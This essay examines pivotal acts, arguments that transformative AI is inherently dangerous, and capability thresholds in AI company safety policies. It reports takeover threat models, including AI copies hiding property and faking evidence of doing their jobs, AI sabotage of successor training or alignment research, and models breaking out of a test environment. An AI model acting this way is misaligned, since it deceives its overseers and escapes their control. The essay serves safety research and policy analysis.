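Nobody can check what will matter in a billion years, so in practice people ask whether an act would stop anyone else from later causing a catastrophe with AI. This is a very high bar. Arbital lists curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market as acts that are not pivotal. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the list looks right so far, because the race to build more powerful AI has continued as before. A world government with a strong system for monitoring dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

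Acts that might qualify include preventing every hostile superintelligence from appearing, and making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today. Another example is an AI scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. They could do a century of work in less than four days, which might be enough to learn how to make AI safe before anyone else built a dangerous one.

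The definition is strict because people can argue that almost anything is relevant to the fate of the world. Someone who studies how self-driving lorries affect jobs could say that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step might be true, but the study would still make very little difference to the fate of the world.

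### The argument that no weak pivotal act exists

Arbital asks whether there is a pivotal act such that an AI able to do it, and not much else, would be a lot safer to build. In 2022 Yudkowsky answered that there is none. The argument is spread over several points of *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, which his organisation, MIRI, has on its website. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

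1. Soon after one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, others will be able to as well. (Yudkowsky's figure is five more within two years.)
2. One of them will build it and lose control unless somebody stops them, so the first developers must use their AI for a pivotal act.
3. People can't carry out a pivotal act by themselves. If they could, they would have no need to wait for AI.
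4. An AI that can do it must therefore solve problems that people can't, in conditions quite unlike its training.
5. The abilities this takes also work on dangerous problems.
6. So no AI is both strong enough for a pivotal act and safe just because it is weak.

This is the dual-use claim with "pivotal" in place of "transformative". It says that the ability a catastrophe requires (D) is no greater than the ability a pivotal act requires (T), or D ≤ T. It doesn't follow that a pivotal AI would do harm. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which can run safely only while people actively maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

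His usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and chose it as an example he could disown because he expects every real pivotal act to be politically unacceptable. He says it slightly overestimates the power needed. An AI might do it by building microscopic machines that find and destroy the chips, but an AI that could build those could also build machines that kill people. A system as inactive as a sponge would be perfectly safe, but it would do nothing to stop a rival.

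The weakest premise is that people can't carry out a pivotal act themselves. Governments already know how to close a data centre, but they lack an agreement to do so and a cheap way to check that everyone is keeping to it. An AI no cleverer than an ordinary inspector might help by reading the records of every large data centre in the world, at a small fraction of what human inspectors would cost. It would be doing work that people could do, and it might not be very dangerous. Yudkowsky would probably reply that the real obstacle is developers who don't want to be stopped, and that cheap inspectors won't change their minds. He may be right, but then the argument depends on a judgement about politics as well as on the nature of intelligence.

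Yudkowsky also cites as evidence that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and failed to find one. This is some evidence, though rather few people have looked. Arbital leaves open that a reader might think of something clever tomorrow.

### Red cars and blue cars

In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues for the premise that useful abilities also work on dangerous problems. He says the methods that are best at solving the problems people care about, and easiest for training to find, will also solve problems that people would rather the AI left alone. His example is that nobody can build an AI that can drive only red cars, because everything it needs to drive a red car also works on a blue one.

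The analogy works when two tasks need the same skills, as driving cars of different colours does, but the tasks in dispute aren't usually that similar. For an AI that designs drugs, designing a poison may be like driving a blue car, while escaping from a data centre may be more like flying an aeroplane. The analogy illustrates how the dual-use claim could be true, but it doesn't show which dangerous tasks are similar enough to the useful ones for the claim to apply.

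One answer to this, in MIRI's list, is that an AI can't practise a pivotal act. It couldn't make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice the first few. So an AI could only manage a pivotal act if it were good at tasks far from its training. This is a strong point about pivotal acts, but it doesn't apply to work that an AI can practise many times, such as processing invoices or writing proofs that a computer can check.

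The 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates the argument as a challenge to name a narrow task that would make a decisive difference. Yudkowsky and Soares ask those who favour an AI that only writes proofs which statement it should prove to keep the next AI from acquiring a biology laboratory. Some people answer that the world should ban every other kind of AI, but then the ban would make the difference, rather than the proofs. Others answer that somebody is bound to think of a suitable statement, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that finding it is the hard part. "I am safe to use" isn't a mathematical statement, and anyone who knew enough to turn it into one could probably design a safe AI without the proof.

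Events since then have supported them on this point. AI has helped solve dozens of leading open problems in mathematics, and none of the proofs has stopped anyone from building a dangerous AI.

But the challenge depends on what counts as making a difference. An AI that only bred better crops might double the world's harvests and change billions of lives, but it would still fail the challenge because it wouldn't stop the next developer. Yudkowsky and Soares separately argue that people began to expect a large economic shift because of ChatGPT, a general system, and not because of a chess computer. That is a reasonable observation about which systems have mattered so far, though it is much weaker than the claim that narrow systems can't matter.

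### Whether one actor has to do it

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agreed in June 2022 that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act. But in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch objects to trying to get the whole change from a single person, institution or AI. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone's chips would frighten other laboratories into racing to act first. It would also have to employ people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, which would worry its own chief executive.

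Critch suggests a "pivotal process" instead, in which many institutions each make part of the change. In the main example, the internet becomes far more secure and gains a network of devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any computer running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it.

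Dividing the transformative task into pieces could undermine the dual-use claim. One AI could look for flaws in software and another could help design the devices, while people negotiated where to put them. No single AI would need to be capable of the whole job, so each might stay below the danger threshold.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter suspected that the pulse devices would in practice be missiles, and asked what the system would do if it decided there was a rogue AI in Russia or China. These are serious problems with the example, and they also suggest that a network of harmless parts could be very dangerous as a whole, as Drexler's many AI services might be.

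A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* raised a related objection to the word "pivotal" itself, arguing that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions, and that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black one is a disaster. An act that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, and one that raised it from 50% to 51% would not. But eighty improvements of one percentage point each would also take the share from 10% to 90%, and weak AI might help with many of those. It is unclear whether anyone could find eighty of them in time, and Arbital is sceptical of small contributions to a large pool of good things.

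### Ability, planning and awareness

An AI that can do something enormous may or may not be able to seize power on its own. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith separated three conditions that together make an AI a serious candidate for doing so:

- Advanced capability: the AI outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done well enough, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy.
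- Agentic planning: the AI makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining and keeping power over people, such as what would happen if the AI had more computers or stopped people from switching it off.

An AI can have some of these properties without the others, as Carlsmith's examples illustrate.

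| System | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | No, because it models only the Go board |
| Self-driving cars of 2021 | Yes, in some cases | Probably not |
| A language model that writes a business plan when asked | Not on that evidence, because it isn't pursuing the plan | Only if it uses what it knows in plans of its own |
| Several systems that together do a chief executive's planning | Yes, as a group | Yes, as a group |

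An AI that made one medical discovery after another would show advanced capability. But the discoveries wouldn't show that it plans or understands power, and it would need to do both to take over by itself. So an AI's usefulness doesn't directly imply that it is dangerous, at least when it acts alone.

Carlsmith nevertheless expects developers to have strong reasons to build AIs that meet all three conditions. Planning and awareness are useful for running a company or a series of experiments. Training one general planner may also be the most efficient way to automate many jobs, and the properties might emerge without anyone intending them. He gives usefulness the most weight, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that other kinds of AI could do the same work. He also warns against being too sure, because translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning,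 and people have often wrongly predicted that AI would need the abilities humans use for a task.

In 2021 Carlsmith noted that existing AI mostly lacked either planning or awareness. The leading models of 2026 work as agents on long tasks, and OpenAI's have broken out of a test environment, so the combination of planning and awareness is no longer hypothetical, though it is still far from a takeover.

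Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks the conditions are much harder to separate. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concerns "STEM-level" AI, which has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. Bensinger argues that an AI doing new science has to be extremely selective about what it thinks about, to avoid wasting time on side issues. He argues that it will then be difficult to stop an AI that is strategic about its own thoughts from being strategic about the outside world. This resembles Barnett and Gillen's argument about hard tasks, but it starts from how an AI manages its thinking rather than from the obstacles it meets.

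Bensinger also offers an easier-to-test version of the definition, in which AI matches smart humans across all the work they do in one hard science. He expects an AI that good at one science to be able to do the others too, and to reason about anything else that people can. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but agents running on it gave up too early on open-ended research. It seems, then, that an AI can do brilliant work in one field without being strategically persistent, which favours Carlsmith's separation. But proving theorems is only part of what mathematicians do, and an AI that could also choose worthwhile questions and pursue them for years might be closer to what Bensinger has in mind.

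The separation is much less reassuring about misuse, because a person can supply the plan and the understanding of power, and the AI needs only advanced capability. Carlsmith defines advanced capability by tasks that confer power, so an AI that has it could be dangerous if misused, almost by definition.

Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low enough to include AIs that might not be very threatening, so an AI that meets it need not be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. He hadn't heard of any capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for the risk, and he doubted that one existed. He also noted that the tasks that confer power change as society and technology change. If he is right, the single threshold D is a simplification, and defining it carefully won't fully fix that.

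Being able to take over is also different from doing it. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that AI meeting all three conditions would be feasible by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by then. A year later he had raised his estimate for catastrophe to more than 10%.

### Defeat by numbers

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly had in mind an AI far more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs wouldn't need to be that intelligent to defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He considers AIs that can do more or less anything a person working remotely can do, and no more, and asks whether they could do this if they all tried to.

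The argument depends on how many copies of an AI its developer could run. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. Using estimates from Cotra's Bio Anchors report, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then rent more computers with money they earned and look for ways to run AI more efficiently, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

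In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a similar scenario in which developers use the computers that trained a model to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though Amodei adds that the physical world or slow software might limit them.

Karnofsky expects that the AIs would acquire property that people couldn't easily shut down, in case people tried to switch off the servers. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or take over a company's computers while faking evidence that they were still doing their jobs. From there they could make money, develop weapons and break into other computers until they were strong enough to attack.

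This adds general ability, numbers and coordination to a labour definition. AI that does half of all paid work could consist of thousands of separate programs, and 300 million copies of a program that processes invoices could no more overthrow a government than one copy could. Karnofsky's AI has the whole range of a remote worker's skills, so adding copies increases what the group can do. He then assumes that the copies act together against people. A labour definition doesn't require this, and the assumption is substantial, because hundreds of millions of AIs would have to agree on a plan without being detected.

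The argument does show that D depends on how many copies there are as well as on how capable each one is. This makes it harder to find a gap between T and D by keeping AI at a human level. A human-level AI has to run in very large numbers, with access to many companies' systems, before it can transform the economy, and it would need the same numbers and access to defeat people. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because doing so will be profitable.

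Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks arguments of this kind overrate intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from other continents. The difference comes from knowledge people have accumulated and shared, and from institutions that help them cooperate. An AI as clever as a person would therefore get most of its power from its place in society. If people didn't let it own property, earn wages or hold office, it might have little power however clever it was. Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, worked on it.

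These are good reasons to doubt that one AI slightly cleverer than people could quickly take over. They are weaker reasons to doubt that hundreds of millions of AIs could, since those AIs could share knowledge and divide up work just as people do, and probably faster. Grace's better reply to Karnofsky is that most of the AIs' effort would go into the jobs people gave them, and only some of the rest into seizing power. But on Karnofsky's figures, even 1% of the copies would outnumber the US armed forces. How reassuring Grace's point is depends on how small a share of the effort would go into seizing power, and on whether people would notice it.

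Grace also suggests comparing AIs with people who have AI tools. If those people can keep up, AIs acting for themselves may never gain an overwhelming lead. In the threshold picture, better-equipped people raise D. The same tools would make the economy more productive, so useful AI could arrive first and help keep later AI from being dangerous. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but sees no good case that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

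### Which ability comes first

The timing matters even to people who accept most of Yudkowsky's premises. Bensinger's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, leaves room for a gap between the first STEM-level AIs and AIs that could kill everyone. Its first premise is that developers will scale up early STEM-level AIs until the AIs understand their situation and could kill everyone. By "early" Bensinger usually means within five years of the point at which a developer can tell that it is able to build a STEM-level AI within a year. The other premises are that such AIs will want to kill people if they can, unless they value human survival; that they won't value it; and that breakthroughs in alignment or global cooperation will not come in time.

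Strictly speaking, the first AI to match human scientists could be harmless, because the argument requires only that somebody builds a deadly one soon afterwards. Bensinger guesses that there won't be many STEM-level AIs before one that could destroy the world, but the argument doesn't depend on this. A few years with AI scientists that couldn't yet take over might be extremely valuable, though Bensinger fears that the technology would spread to careless developers in that time.

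Carlsmith is more hopeful about using such a period, which he calls a "sweet spot". In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. One reason is that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem itself, since it would want its more powerful successors to share its goals. He concludes that somebody would probably have AI able to do this research for at least some time before a loss of control.

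Carlsmith reasons from danger to usefulness, the opposite direction from the dual-use claim. His argument gives T ≤ D when the useful task is alignment research and the dangerous one is taking over. That is compatible with the dual-use claim if the two thresholds are equal, but then the sweet spot has no width. We can spend time in the sweet spot only if T is lower than D, and the point about rogue AIs doesn't establish that.

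It may not even establish that T ≤ D. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs win by making many copies of themselves, and perfect copies have the same goals from the start. The AIs could put off designing a successor until after they had won. An AI that knows nothing about alignment could also help someone release a pathogen, so if misuse counts, D could be well below T.

An ability is also useful only if people can draw on it. Carlsmith worries that AIs might deliberately sabotage or withhold research, and that even well-behaved ones might produce work that nobody can judge. He is fairly optimistic about research that experiments or formal methods can check, but much less so about conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He hopes that having AI do experimental research will help people learn to judge the conceptual work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than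 You Think* (2026) is more pessimistic. It warns that AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones, so reviewers could miss errors that would be easy to fix, and that AIs with shared training may make related mistakes that are hard to spot in a large body of research.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI could be capable enough to help with the problem of dangerous AI without being dangerous itself. They think alignment research, like superhuman persuasion, takes an AI so capable that people would already need to have aligned it. The same goes for inventing technology to stop the spread of dangerous AI, because people couldn't reliably tell whether the AI's blueprints were safe to build.

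In a talk at Anthropic, which he posted as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith presented the problem as a race between the capability of the most powerful AI a developer has built and the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. AI can raise both by speeding up capability and safety research, and people can also slow down the first. On this view, an AI capable of dangerous things is acceptable as long as knowledge of how to control it stays ahead. Carlsmith's plan could therefore work even if the dual-use claim is true, although a sweet spot would make it much easier to start.

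### Transformation without power over others

Strategic definitions give the dual-use claim its strongest support, but some of that support comes from the wording. If transformative AI must be able to defeat every rival, and the rivals are people, then it must by definition be able to defeat people, whatever the facts about AI. The argument is more informative for pivotal acts that don't overpower anyone, such as making people more intelligent. In those cases, the claim also depends on whether an AI able to do this could do something terrible, which people can investigate.

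The definitions also leave out most of what economists and scientists mean by a transformation. AI could raise growth to 30% a year, or cure every known disease, without qualifying as pivotal if other developers could still build something dangerous. An AI that burned all the GPUs would qualify even though it made the world poorer and set back much of science. A government deciding how to handle AI in hospitals would learn very little from knowing that an AI able to burn all the GPUs must be dangerous.

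Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute starts with adoption rather than power. In their view, an AI that transforms medicine is one that doctors use, and whether it could also outwit an army is a separate question.

Power is also hard to test for. Nobody can run a trial in which an AI attempts to defeat humanity, and an AI that fails at something smaller might only be waiting for a better opportunity. Testers can look for skills on Carlsmith's list, such as hacking and persuasion, but they would still have to judge how much power those skills give an AI together.

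## From 2023: danger thresholds in company policies and law

Most definitions of transformative AI specify how useful or powerful an AI must be, and leave the danger threshold, D, vague. A rule that requires safeguards for dangerous models needs a precise threshold, because somebody has to decide which models it covers. The most precise definitions of dangerous AI therefore come from governments and AI companies, which began writing them in 2023.

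### A model defined by its dangers

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". It covered large, broadly trained models with many uses, but only if they were, or could easily be made, very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

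Despite its name, this definition didn't assume the dual-use claim. A model that excelled at law, accounting and materials science but was poor at every dangerous task would have fallen outside it, so officials couldn't infer danger from usefulness alone. The order also covered models whose developers had added safeguards, so coverage depended on a model's underlying ability.

Checking every large model for dangerous abilities would have been slow, though. Until officials wrote a technical standard, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is easy to apply, but training compute measures general ability at best, so using it meant treating general ability as a stand-in for danger. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower limit makes sense only if a narrow model could be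 dangerous without being very capable in general.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later laws have also combined computing limits with lists of dangerous tasks.

### The parts of a threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such an ability a "tripwire". Under the if-then rule that goes with it, if a model has the ability, the developer delays the model until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help.

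A threshold for misuse has four parts: who gets the help, what they are trying to do, how much difference the AI makes, and how much harm could follow. The difference the AI makes, called uplift, is how much more a person can achieve with the AI than with other available tools.

The danger an AI adds depends heavily on how many people could use its help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have enough background to use an AI's help with a weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. That makes about one attempt a year. If the AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 6%, and a success would do $1 trillion of damage, the AI adds $50 billion a year in expected damage. If only ten specialists could use the help and the other numbers stayed the same, it would add $50 million a year. This is why companies worry so much about novices, even though specialists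 could do more with the same model.

Uplift also has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points over the model before it. Together they raise the chance by 50 points. But a threshold that compares each model with whatever is already on the market might never be crossed, because each increase is small. Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year avoids this.

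Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also allowed for society's response. For example, AI could be very useful for fraud, but after the first incidents banks might spend more on detecting fraud, possibly with the same AI, and prevent most of the damage. Tighter controls on ordering synthetic DNA could also make a model's biological knowledge less dangerous.

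### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it no longer promises to follow unless other companies do too. Reaching a threshold in the policy now triggers planned safeguards and a public argument about risk, but not necessarily a pause.

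Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had revised the novel-weapons threshold in May. The older wording is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| Part | Known weapons | Novel weapons, before May 2026 | Novel weapons, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
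| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What they do | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | Design a new weapon and use it, doing every step themselves |
| Uplift | "Significantly help" | "Significantly help" | Replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
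| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The revision lowered how destructive the weapon had to be but raised how much the model had to contribute. The new wording covers a model that could replace the missing specialist for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, which the old wording did not. It no longer covers a model that greatly speeds up a team's work on something much worse if the team still needs the specialist. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat it is worried about more closely.

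The new wording is also more precise about uplift than the vague "significantly help". Testers can at least imagine comparing a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist. It also sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But a real comparison would be very hard to run, because there are so few specialists and nobody can let the teams finish the job.

These thresholds require different levels of capability, which matters for the dual-use claim. An AI that designs new medicines probably has some of the rare expertise needed to make a novel weapon, but making a known weapon mostly requires existing knowledge. The weak version of the claim needs only one dangerous task at or below the transformative threshold, so the known-weapons threshold, which is lower, is the one to compare with it.

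Anthropic's models have already reached this threshold. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The general public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards, while vetted users can get Mythos, which has fewer. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The threshold applies to the ability Fable and Mythos share, and the safeguards determine who can use that ability.

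The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the later Mythos 5.2 does not meet the novel-weapons threshold, but complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic hasn't made clear what test result would have changed its mind. Scores rise with each model, and each time the company decides that they haven't risen enough. The lack of a fixed test result is partly deliberate. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because it thought they could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and began requiring an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. Such an argument can account for new evidence, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the threshold has moved.

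Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers harm that an AI might do without a malicious user. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal its actions, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic expects this to apply mainly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. The same model might meet this threshold in one company but not in another where it has less access, so D for sabotage isn't a property of the model alone.

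### The automated research threshold

Anthropic's most ambitious threshold is for AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of leading researchers. It applies to fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The company currently tests its AI only on AI research, because that field probably suits AI's strengths and is easier to assess.

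An AI company can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- **Replacement:** its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of 5.
- **Acceleration:** AI capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

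The replacement test is a capability definition. It resembles PASTA confined to one field, but adds a condition on cost. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would qualify, but models that did it for $50 billion would not. The acceleration test is closer to an effect definition, because it depends on the pace of progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the acceleration threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

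The difference is large, and the policy illustrates part of it with arithmetic. If developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and find algorithms 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than 18-fold.

The test is even harder to meet because better research mostly affects the algorithms. If computing power still grows only 3-fold in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81-fold overall, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). On these figures, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic research to double the pace of progress overall, unless it also helped the company get more computing power.

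More productive researchers may not make proportionally faster progress either, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. If progress grew with the square root of research effort, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress only 41% faster, and tripling the pace would take nine times the productivity. The square root is only an example, but it shows how a company could truthfully report that AI had doubled its researchers' productivity and still be well short of the threshold.

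Anthropic changed the test again in July. Under the April wording, the company had to compare its rate of progress with the rate it would have expected without AI's help. Now the rate must also be double the fastest the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index. Research has become harder, so it would now gain only 5 without AI, but with AI it still gains 10. The company would have met the April test but would fail the July one, which requires 20. Google DeepMind's steady pace in 2026 could conceal a large contribution from AI in the same way.

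Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well continue. That is reasonable for predicting an explosion in AI progress, but the new test is a worse measure of what a model can do, because two equally capable models could fall on different sides of it if one arrived when research was getting harder. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

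### Applying the research threshold

Testing models against an earlier and much lower version of the threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, was already difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

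METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). By then most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. According to the review, the company's decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A survey of so few people, all with a stake in the company, is a weak basis for a decision about catastrophic risk, even though they presumably know the work better than anybody.

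According to METR, Anthropic also argued that because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, there was very little risk of its automating any other kind of research. This follows only if AI always learns to do AI research before other kinds of research. An AI could be further ahead in another field, such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was seeing some acceleration in its models' ability to automate research. On 9 November, the company published a system card stating that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended its prospectus for investors to state that it had met the threshold, as Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this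 statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. The acceleration test allows for this, since it covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects. But this also means a company can meet a capability threshold before any model it has released has the capability.

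Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 meets the threshold too. He cites a METR estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and a separate estimate of 1.88 for the rate of progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Since the threshold is 2, he argues, Anthropic can't confidently place the model below it. He is right about that, although METR's figure was for a stronger internal model. But the estimates are also too uncertain to show that the model is above the threshold, so Mythos 5.2 counts as dangerous only if the company must rule the danger out, not if somebody must demonstrate it.

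### When faster science counts as danger

The automated research threshold treats very fast research as dangerous in itself, because it could upset the balance of power. Other thresholds describe a dangerous task, such as making a weapon.

That removes what looked like the best counterexample to the dual-use claim, an AI that designs much better solar cells and knows nothing about viruses or bombs. Energy is on Anthropic's list of fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. If one country suddenly had nearly free energy and its rivals didn't, it could gain much industrial and military power. The solar AI would then count as dangerous, but only because "dangerous" now includes upsetting the balance of power as well as causing a catastrophe. This wider meaning makes the dual-use claim much easier to believe, because almost any transformation shifts power towards whoever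 controls it.

The danger from AI that can do AI research is mostly indirect. Anthropic worries that AI capabilities could improve so quickly that all the other threats on its list, and more, would soon follow. The model that meets the threshold might not be able to make a weapon or escape from anyone, but its successors might, and they could arrive before anybody had prepared for them. Bensinger makes the same kind of argument about the first AIs to match human scientists.

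So for automated AI research, the transformative task is also the dangerous task, which makes the dual-use claim true by definition. This is less trivial than the same result for autonomous weapons, because there is an argument for why the research is dangerous. But that argument is about what happens after somebody builds the AI and uses it to make better ones. It doesn't show that the AI itself has a dangerous ability that its developers could find by testing it.

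### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the tripwires

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels for each danger, "High" and "Critical". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Karnofsky's tripwires came earlier, in December 2024. For automated research, they all combine a test of whether AI can replace researchers with a test of how much it speeds up research, but the numbers differ a lot.

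| Threshold | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tripwire | All the tasks of the main research teams at a leading company, at similar cost | Dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
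| Google DeepMind | Any team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All research scientists and engineers, within 5 times the cost | Twice the rate without AI, and twice the fastest past rate |

An AI that tripled the rate of progress would meet Anthropic's acceleration test but not OpenAI's Critical test, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a tripling counts as substantial, which it presumably does. An AI could therefore be dangerous by one company's definition and not by another's, even if the companies agreed about what it can do.

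The companies agree more closely on weapons. OpenAI's High level for biology covers a model that gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. Anthropic's known-weapons threshold is nearly the same but has a different baseline. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to actors with low to medium resources and to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which depends on the chance of an attack as well as the help the model gives. Expected harm is closer to what matters, but to measure it testers also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

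Agreement between the companies is only modest evidence that they chose the right level, because they read each other's policies. Karnofsky noted that none of the early policies explained how the company chose its thresholds. He also thought the wording was too loose. For instance, in 2024 OpenAI's policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", which leaves a tester to guess how much assistance is meaningful.

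He proposed six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to develop far more destructive weapons of those kinds
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
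- automating or greatly accelerating AI research

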